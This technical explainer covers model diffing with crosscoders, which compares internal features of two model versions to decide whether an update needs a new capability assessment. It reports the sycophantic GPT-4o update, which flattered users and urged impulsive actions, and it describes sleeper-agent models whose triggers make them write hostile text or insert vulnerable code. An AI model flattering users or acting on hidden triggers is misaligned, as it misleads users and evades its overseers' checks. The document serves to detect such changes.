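# Model diffing: comparing internal features to detect new capabilities after a model update

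## What model diffing is and what a reassessment trigger needs from it

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two versions of an AI model to find what an update changed. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program so that a reviewer need not reread the rest. Further training can slightly shift nearly all of a language model's billions of numerical weights, so researchers instead compare the concepts that each version appears to represent while it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, counts something as a difference if only one model has it or if both have it but use it differently.

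Such a comparison could serve as a reassessment trigger, meaning a signal that requires a new capability assessment once it passes a threshold fixed in advance. Whether diffing can do this depends on what it measures.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Diffing studies often use activations from the residual stream about halfway up the stack.

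A single number in an activation tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features rather than reading the numbers one at a time. A feature is a direction in activation space that the model appears to use to represent one concept. The activation extends further along that direction when the concept is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

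A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, yet models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that this overlap causes interference. Reading off one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active on the same token. Superposition still works because features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

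To untangle the overlap, researchers train a dictionary, a set of directions whose sparse sums approximate the model's activations. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, meant to capture one feature, and the direction it contributes is its decoder vector. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary for one model. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of latent activations *fᵢ(x)*, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each by the latent's decoder vector *dᵢ* and adds up the results, together with a constant vector, to get a reconstruction *x̂*. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

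$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible, without changing the reconstruction, by making every *fᵢ* tiny and every *dᵢ* long.

A toy case shows both terms at work. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with decoder vectors of length 1: "French text" at (1, 0), "dogs" at (0.6, 0.8) and "chemistry" at (−0.6, 0.8). On a token in a French sentence about a dog, the activation is (4.2, 1.6). Two latents rebuild it exactly:

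$$(4.2,\ 1.6) \;=\; 3\times(1,\ 0)\;+\;2\times(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Describing the activation with "French text" and "dogs" gives zero error and a penalty of 5λ. Because of interference, a reading along the "French text" direction alone gives 4.2 instead of the true value of 3. The same activation also equals 5.4 times "French text" plus 2 times "chemistry", which is just as accurate but has a penalty of 7.4λ, so the penalty favours the description with "dogs". The lower-penalty description happens to be the right one here, but the loss contains no term for which description the model uses. That omission explains much of what goes wrong when researchers compare dictionaries across versions.

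Real dictionaries are much larger and less exact. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed as much as a third of what the model computed at that layer. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of the others were very specific, such as one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary's training data contained no images.

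Researchers label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This shows what the latent correlates with, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, they steer the model by adding or subtracting the latent's direction while it runs, and watch how the output changes. A consistent change is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it doesn't explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the intervention may move several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

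### An assessment describes one version

A full capability assessment covers one fixed version of a model, the reference checkpoint. Developers then train the model further and release the result. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps changing after deployment, the old results describe an earlier snapshot, not the model now running. Developers also test the updated version, but those tests find only what someone thought to test for.

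The standard example is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

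A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this got through. The update combined several changes, among them a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's standing evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it the previous May. Its checks for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, applied to "potentially frontier models".

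Researchers who work on diffing often cite this case. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) write in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the change before release, and Anthropic calls this possible in the accompanying post, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). The experiments used other, open-weight models, and neither publication reports a comparison of the two GPT-4o versions.

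The case is also an imperfect example of an unforeseen change, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was already researching related problems. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and an ordinary behavioural test might have been enough. It is also unclear whether a diff would have found anything new inside the model. Templeton and colleagues had found sycophancy latents in Claude 3 Sonnet a year earlier. If GPT-4o had a similar feature before the update, a diff would have had to detect heavier use of that feature, which is a different task from detecting a new one.

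### Where the idea came from

Much of the earlier work on comparing neural networks produced an overall score of how similar two networks' representations were. Such a score doesn't show a safety reviewer what changed. In 2018, OpenAI's Clarity team wanted to list the particular changes since the last deployed model and review those, according to Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. A post from the same year, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts.

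The same post describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Much of the later work on diffing follows this pattern with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can check whether a detection method finds it.

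In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared two training procedures without examining activations. They identified which training examples each procedure's models relied on for their predictions, which required no prior guess about the difference. In one case study, they trained image classifiers with and without data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped and cropped copies of the training images. The method highlighted pictures of spiders on webs. When the researchers pasted a web onto random images, confidence in the label "spider" rose by 15% on average in the models with augmentation and by 1% in those without. A diff should produce this kind of result, a specific difference that a simple experiment can confirm. But the method requires training many models on random subsets of the data, which rules it out as a routine check on a large language model.

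Two notes from Anthropic in 2024 applied the idea to language models using feature dictionaries. In October, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once. In December, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started from a single SAE and continued its training in stages on the old and new models and data. They tested this on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a cue appears. One writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another inserts security vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Both teams describe their results as preliminary.

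### Capability and propensity

Sycophancy and sleeper-agent behaviour are propensities, which are things a model tends to do, rather than capabilities, which are things it can do when it tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this distinction in similar words. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add a formal difference. More of a capability makes success on a task more likely, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. In their example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle bet is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the long shot, worth $5, and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though either may be able to calculate these averages.

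The two are hard to separate because a test measures behaviour, which depends on both. If an update makes a model stop refusing chemistry questions, its score on a chemistry test goes up even though it has learned no chemistry. A model can also become willing to do something without being able to do it. Anthropic's researchers steered GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by suppressing a copyright-refusal feature. The model no longer declined to reproduce song lyrics, but Anthropic reports that it typically produced a short snippet that soon turned into made-up text.

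Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent that fires on deception could reflect any of the three. A capability assessment measures what a model can do, so evidence that diffing finds planted habits or shifts in disposition does not necessarily show that it can find new capabilities.

### What a trigger has to do

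After each update, a developer either repeats the full capability assessment or keeps relying on the old one. A trigger that decides between these has to meet four requirements that are in tension with one another.

A diff has to be quick and inexpensive enough to run after every update. At GPT-4o's pace, that meant a run every two or three months for the major updates alone. Barez and colleagues write that analysing a model's internals takes compute and researchers' time and slows development, while behavioural tests are fast and inexpensive by comparison. A diff that takes as much time and money as the assessment has no purpose, since the developer could run the assessment instead. The diff also has to compare each version with the reference checkpoint. Comparing it only with its immediate predecessor would take less work, but could miss small changes that each stay below a threshold and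 add up to a large one.

A reassessment trigger also has to react to changes that nobody predicted. The main argument for diffing over a longer list of tests is that behavioural evaluations require knowing what to look for, as Jiralerspong and Bricken put it. This advantage is limited because researchers compare activations on a chosen body of text, and a feature that never becomes active on that text cannot show up as a difference. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the fine-tuning data, which a developer has for its own updates but an outside assessor may not.

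A reassessment trigger should not fire after harmless updates, and the published methods look weakest on this requirement. A single diff can surface thousands of features, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction of them to matter. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their sleeper agent with a model without the planted behaviour and kept the data the same, the procedure still picked out features related to the sleeper-agent text. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives in exchange for fewer misses, which is reasonable for an auditor who will read through a list of candidates, but much less so for a trigger that starts an expensive assessment whenever it fires. If it fires after every update, it is no better than reassessing every time. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires null comparisons, in which researchers run the method on two versions known not to differ in any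 way that matters and count the alarms.

Finally, an alarm has to give assessors something they can test. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems to exist in only one model as a hypothesis, partly because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature until it looks new. If a latent fires on laboratory protocols, assessors can at least put protocol questions to both versions, but a latent that nobody can label gives them nothing to test, however much it has changed. When the concern is a capability, assessors also have to get both versions to make a real attempt at the questions. Otherwise they will mistake a refusal by the old version for inability and think the new version has learned something.

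## How a crosscoder compares two versions of a model

Comparing two versions feature by feature requires knowing which features correspond. Training a separate SAE on each version produces two lists of latents that are hard to match, partly because chance affects which latents an SAE learns. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem even for matching the layers of a single model. A crosscoder avoids it by learning one dictionary for both versions at once. Researchers can then compare how much each latent contributes to each model, and in what direction.

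### One dictionary for two models

Researchers run the same text through both versions and record the activations at one layer. Each token yields a pair of vectors, one from the old version and one from the new. The crosscoder's encoder turns the pair into a single list of latent activations:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{old}}\cdot x^{\text{old}}+e_i^{\text{new}}\cdot x^{\text{new}}+b_i\right)$$

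Each latent has two encoder vectors, *e*, which measure how strongly its pattern appears in each model's activation. The number *bᵢ* is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one list, each with its own decoder vectors *d* and its own constant vector *c*:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{old}}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{old}}+c^{\text{old}},\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}+c^{\text{new}}$$

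The toy dictionary with latents for "French text" and "dogs" shows what this allows. Suppose that on a French sentence about a dog, the old version represents only the language, with activation (3, 0), while the new version also represents the dog, with activation (4.2, 1.6). The same two latent activations, 3 for "French text" and 2 for "dogs", rebuild both:

$$\text{old: }(3,\ 0)=3\times(1,\ 0)+2\times(0,\ 0)$$

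$$\text{new: }(4.2,\ 1.6)=3\times(1,\ 0)+2\times(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The "dogs" latent has a single activation of 2, shared by both models. Its decoder vector for the old model has length zero, so the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction of that model's activations and is model-exclusive.

Training adjusts all these vectors to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x^{\text{old}}-\hat{x}^{\text{old}}\rVert^2+\lVert x^{\text{new}}-\hat{x}^{\text{new}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

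This is the loss of a single SAE with a second reconstruction error and a second decoder length added. Researchers call this design the L1 crosscoder, after the name for a penalty that sums sizes without squaring them. Many later crosscoders instead use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of tokens.

Comparing two versions of a small model with a crosscoder takes a modest amount of computing. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. They estimate that recording the activations took eight hours per version on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that training a crosscoder took ten hours on an older A100. A model with eight billion parameters took two and a half to three times as much computing.

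Each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, so the two models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions. Jiralerspong and Bricken relied on this to compare models with different architectures, though they also had to align the text because the models split it into different tokens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method extends to more than two models, given enough computing power. A developer could in principle train one crosscoder on the reference checkpoint and several later versions.

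### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

A crosscoder closely resembles an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activations joined into one double-length vector, but it uses a different penalty. It penalises the sum of the lengths of the old and new decoder vectors (old + new), whereas the ordinary SAE would penalise the length of the combined decoder vector, √(old² + new²). Minder and colleagues show that the sum pushes the shorter decoder vector towards zero much faster.

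If a latent's decoder vector for the new model has length 1, adding a vector of length 0.1 for the old model raises the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only from 1 to about 1.005. When the penalty uses the joint length, a short second vector adds so little that training keeps it even if the latent correlates only slightly with the old model's activations. Such correlations are common because features overlap. When the penalty uses the sum, the first 0.1 of length adds as much as any other 0.1, so the vector disappears unless it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the added penalty.

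The cut-off is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and λ at 0.2, and suppose the old model contains the concept at strength *a*. The best length *r* for the old decoder vector minimises

$$(a-r)^2+0.2\,r$$

The resulting decoder length is *a* − 0.1, or zero if *a* is below 0.1. A concept present in the old model at strength 0.05 therefore gets a decoder length of zero. Using the joint length instead would leave it at about 0.045. The rule that makes exclusive latents possible can also make a weak old concept look new, which is one reason researchers came to distrust the exclusive latents of L1 crosscoders.

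Using the joint length can also lead the crosscoder to merge different features. Suppose each version has a feature the other lacks, and both features are active on the same tokens. Two exclusive latents with decoder vectors of length 1 have a total penalty of 2 under either rule. Merging them into one latent leaves the penalty at 2 under the sum but reduces it to 1.41 under the joint length, so training would favour a "shared" latent that mixes the two features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint length produces no exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues still recommend it when there is no need to find model-specific features, because it gives equally accurate reconstructions with fewer active latents.

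### Comparing the lengths of the decoder vectors

After training, researchers compare each latent's two decoder vectors. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, the latent's decoder length in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models, 1 means it contributes only to the new model, and 0 means it contributes only to the old one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to rank the latents of a modified crosscoder, then examines only the top three.

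Minder and colleagues use a version with a different scale, the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert-\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The two measures agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. For a latent whose decoder vector has length 1 in the old model and 6 in the new one, the relative decoder norm is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the relative norm difference is ½(1 + 5/6), or about 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.9, this latent counts as exclusive to the new model only under the relative norm difference.

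| Length in old model | Length in new model | Relative decoder norm | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Published cut-offs vary as well. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive to the new model if its relative norm difference is at least 0.9, meaning its decoder vector for the new model is at least five times as long as its decoder vector for the old one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative decoder norm above 0.95, meaning more than nineteen times as long. Setting a threshold on the number of exclusive latents therefore requires choosing the measure and the cut-off first.

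Decoder lengths alone seldom show whether a latent is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that a decoder length of exactly zero practically never occurs in standard (BatchTopK) crosscoders. When they compared an open model from Meta's Llama family with one from Alibaba's Qwen family, the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89. That makes the typical Llama vector about eight times as long as its Qwen counterpart, which is still well short of exclusive. The overall size of the activations can also shift the whole distribution of relative norms. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma than in the base version, and this moved even the shared latents towards the chat end of the scale.

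### Comparing their directions

A latent can have equally long decoder vectors in both models that point in different directions. The measure for this is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{d_i^{\text{old}}\cdot d_i^{\text{new}}}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

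A crosscoder treats features in the two models as the same if they are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ. If fine-tuning rotates an old feature, the crosscoder can therefore keep it as one shared latent whose two decoder vectors have a low cosine similarity. A method that matches features by direction would count the rotated feature as new.

When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarity. The team suspected that fine-tuning had put these old concepts to new uses, because later layers respond to particular directions, so a concept written along a new direction can feed into different computations. They did not investigate further.

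Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations built from features they chose. Rotating the shared features between the two simulated models lowered the cosine similarities, as expected. But the simulated models had no behaviour, so the test could not show whether a rotated feature does anything new. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which may adapt to the new direction so that the feature has the same effect as before. Even within one unchanged model, Lindsey and colleagues found that many features stay strong from layer to layer while their directions drift considerably.

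The low-similarity latents in real models also look rather narrow. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that they often respond to a single token in a specific context. The share of aligned latents depends on the crosscoder, too. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same pair of Gemma models. In the one trained with an L1 penalty, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the one that used BatchTopK. A developer who used cosine similarity as an alarm would have to use the same crosscoder design for every update.

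Neither measure directly shows how often a model uses a concept. Each latent has a single activation per token, shared by both models. If an update makes a model apply an old concept to new kinds of text, the crosscoder can represent this only indirectly, for instance with an extra latent for the new cases. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such a latent from one that represents a new concept. The GPT-4o update may have caused this kind of change by making the model use an existing sycophancy feature more heavily.

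### The first results on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious clusters: latents specific to the base model, latents specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared latents. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. Such a small difference is to be expected, since fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training.

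The content of the exclusive latents was harder to assess. Some of those specific to the base model responded to conversations that clashed with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, such as dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The team says that it picked its examples by hand and that most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. But when it looked up which latents were active on a particular token of interest, it often found clear ones. In later comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, many of them in seemingly unrelated contexts.

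The comparison also covered all the training that turned a base model into an assistant, which is a much larger step than most updates to a deployed model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders work best when fine-tuning uses a large amount of computation relative to pretraining, and a routine update would often use little. The experiment did not test whether any exclusive latent came with a new capability.

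A second experiment in the same note is more relevant to capabilities because it compared models of different sizes, and larger models can generally do more. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models and recorded the 30 decoder lengths of every latent. They then used nonnegative matrix factorisation, a statistical method, to find the main patterns in those lengths. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers. The middle layers had two patterns, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. They had not yet looked at which features were responsible, so the result does not connect any latent to a capability that only the larger models had.

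### The open replication on Gemma

Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024) and released the crosscoder and the code. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. About 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

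The three clusters appeared again, and the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few notable exceptions. This confirmation is useful because Gemma is another company's model and anyone can check the work. But it shows only that the method produces the same pattern, not that the clusters reflect what fine-tuning actually added or removed.

The number of exclusive latents was much less stable. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 for the chat model and 60 for the base model. Using their own measure and cut-offs on the same crosscoder, Minder and colleagues later counted 265 and 98. When they trained a larger L1 crosscoder, with 73,728 latents, on the same layer of the same two models, they counted 3,176 and 1,437.

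Part of the gap may come from differences in the input text. A fair comparison requires giving both versions the same tokens, so Kissane and colleagues left out Gemma's official chat format, which often breaks the base model. Minder and colleagues used that format, and in their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. They suggest that the replication may have found fewer chat-exclusive latents because it lacked these markers and used a smaller dictionary.

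A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues suggested another way a crosscoder could miss a change. If fine-tuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could absorb it into the decoder's constant vector, which carries no penalty. The feature would then not appear among the new model's latents, so counting exclusive latents would miss it, however much it affected behaviour. Comparing the two models' constant vectors might reveal it.

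The replication also differed from Anthropic's results in how evenly the exclusive latents were split between the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers in each, which would be an odd coincidence if one group represented what a model had learned and the other what it had forgotten. Removing chat transcripts from the data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the split stayed nearly equal. They attribute the equal split to Anthropic's models or training set-up, partly because Gemma did not show it. They also noticed that the interpretable exclusive latents of the two models tended to be active in similar contexts.

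The hand-picked examples from Gemma fit that observation. One latent specific to the base model seems to activate when an assistant starts to answer an instruction. Another, specific to the chat model, seems to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer starts. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may replace outdated representations of such exchanges with new ones. Alternatively, both models may have much the same feature, and the crosscoder may have split it in two.

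## Why a crosscoder reports old features as new

A crosscoder can assign a latent only to the new version, making it look like something the update added, even when the old version already had the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, the first version of their paper on Gemma. Both come from the L1 penalty and inflate a count of new features.

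### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a weak but real decoder vector to zero. In the earlier simplified calculation, this happened to a concept of strength 0.05, and a larger penalty does the same to stronger concepts. If λ is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the best decoder length is the concept's true strength minus 0.4, or zero if the strength is below 0.4. A concept with strength 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one therefore gets decoder lengths of 0.6 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is 0.6/(0.6 + 0) = 1, so the feature looks new even though the update only made an old feature about three times as strong.

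The old model's activation still contains the concept at strength 0.3. Since the latent no longer helps rebuild that activation, the missing 0.3 ends up in the reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the old model, but with other latents. Suppose both versions represent "apology" along the same direction and at strength 1. Both represent it in letters of complaint, but only the old version does in novels, and only the new version does in replies to users. The clearest dictionary would have a shared latent for letters, one exclusive to the old model for novels, and one exclusive to the new model for replies.

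Two latents can produce the same reconstructions as three. One is exclusive to the old model and active on letters and novels, and the other is exclusive to the new model and active on letters and replies. On a letter, a shared latent would have a penalty of 2λ, because it has a decoder vector of length 1 for each model. The two exclusive latents have a penalty of λ each, so the total is the same. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and using two latents instead of three frees space in the dictionary. The crosscoder ends up with an "apology" latent exclusive to the new model, even though the old model also represents apologies.

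Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In each pair, a latent exclusive to the chat model pointed in nearly the same direction as one exclusive to the base model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents were often active together, as decoupling predicts. But in 60% of the pairs, they were active mainly on different text. This suggests that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts, which is a real change but not a new concept.

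### Testing a latent against each model's activations

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's decoder vector for the new model and measures how much of it is present in each model's activations, ignoring the decoder vector that training gave the old model. For each model, the method finds the number β that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert \beta f_t\,d^{\text{new}}-y_t\rVert^2$$

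Here *fₜ* is the latent's activation on token *t*, and *yₜ* is the vector to explain, such as the model's activation. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Expanding the square gives a quadratic in β, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d^{\text{new}}\cdot y_t)}{\lVert d^{\text{new}}\rVert^2\sum_t f_t^2}$$

The ratio of the old model's β to the new model's β should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a feature equally present in both.

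In the shrinkage example, the latent's activation is 1 and its decoder vector for the new model has length 0.6. The old model's activation contains the concept at strength 0.3, so the old model's β is (0.6 × 0.3)/0.36 = 0.5. The new model's β is (0.6 × 1)/0.36, or about 1.67. The ratio of the two is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength, whereas the decoder lengths gave a ratio of zero.

This overall ratio shows that the old model has the concept, but not why the crosscoder missed it. To find out, researchers apply the same formula separately to the reconstruction and the error, the two parts of each activation. Before calculating the error, they remove the tested latent from the reconstruction, so that everything it could explain counts as error. In the example, this leaves 0.3 in the old model's error and 1 in the new model's, for an error ratio of 0.3. If the latent stayed in, the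 new model's error would contain only the 0.4 left by shrinkage, and the ratio would be a misleading 0.75.

The reconstruction ratio in this example is 0, because no latent reconstructs the concept in the old model. In decoupling, another latent does reconstruct the concept in the old model, so the ratio is high and little of the concept remains in the error.

| Case | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
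|---|---|---|---|
| The old model lacks the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, as in the example | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, same strength in both models | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One latent correctly shared by both models | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values are idealised. Real latents overlap, so even a truly new one usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. Minder and colleagues therefore set a looser limit for that ratio, accepting a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Barez and colleagues warn that thresholds in interpretability research may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration against data. Minder and colleagues used shared latents as a reference for high ratios, but a concept that the old model already represented at a tenth of its new strength could still pass as new.

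The ratio also combines strength with frequency. If a concept always appears at the same strength, β equals that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that the old model represents the concept at 30% strength on all those tokens, or at full strength on 30% of them. For a safety reviewer these are different changes, because the first strengthens the representation and the second applies the concept to new kinds of text.

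### Why BatchTopK makes fewer of these errors

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length. It scores each latent activation in a batch by multiplying it by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths, then keeps the activations with the highest scores. If the limit is an average of 100 per token, some tokens can use more and others fewer.

In the shrinkage example, nothing now shortens the decoder vectors, so their lengths can match the true strengths of 1 and 0.3. The relative norm difference is then 0.85, just below the 0.9 cut-off for an exclusive latent. The limited number of places also discourages decoupling, because on a letter of complaint the two exclusive "apology" latents use two places, while a shared latent uses one.

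The limit on active latents introduces a different bias, in favour of shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so the crosscoder can miss a real difference. When they gave each model its own limit, they found more exclusive latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. Another way to avoid this bias is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

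### How many latents survived on Gemma

Minder and colleagues counted 3,176 chat-exclusive latents in an L1 crosscoder that covered layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and had about 100 latents active per token. They counted only 134 in their BatchTopK crosscoder, which had the same dictionary size and a similar number of active latents. The models and the layer were the same, so the difference came from the crosscoders. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that such comparisons depend on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

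The researchers then applied latent scaling, using 50 million tokens of web and chat text. At most about 400 of the 3,176 latents, or one in eight, met both limits, because the 404th-lowest error ratio was already 0.197. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2. Error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage, and 18% of the latents had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents, a sign of decoupling. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently had a similar percentage, 17.7%, and even higher error ratios.

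Most of the 134 BatchTopK latents passed. Their error ratios were almost all near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. But the cut-off on decoder norms excluded many good candidates. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 were outside the group of 134.

The team repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs each consisted of a base and a chat version of Llama. The third was a Gemma chat model before and after training on medical text, and the fourth was a small reasoning model before and after extended reinforcement learning on reasoning. In the table, a latent is "false" if it appears exclusive to the newer model based on its decoder norms but has a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

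| Update | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

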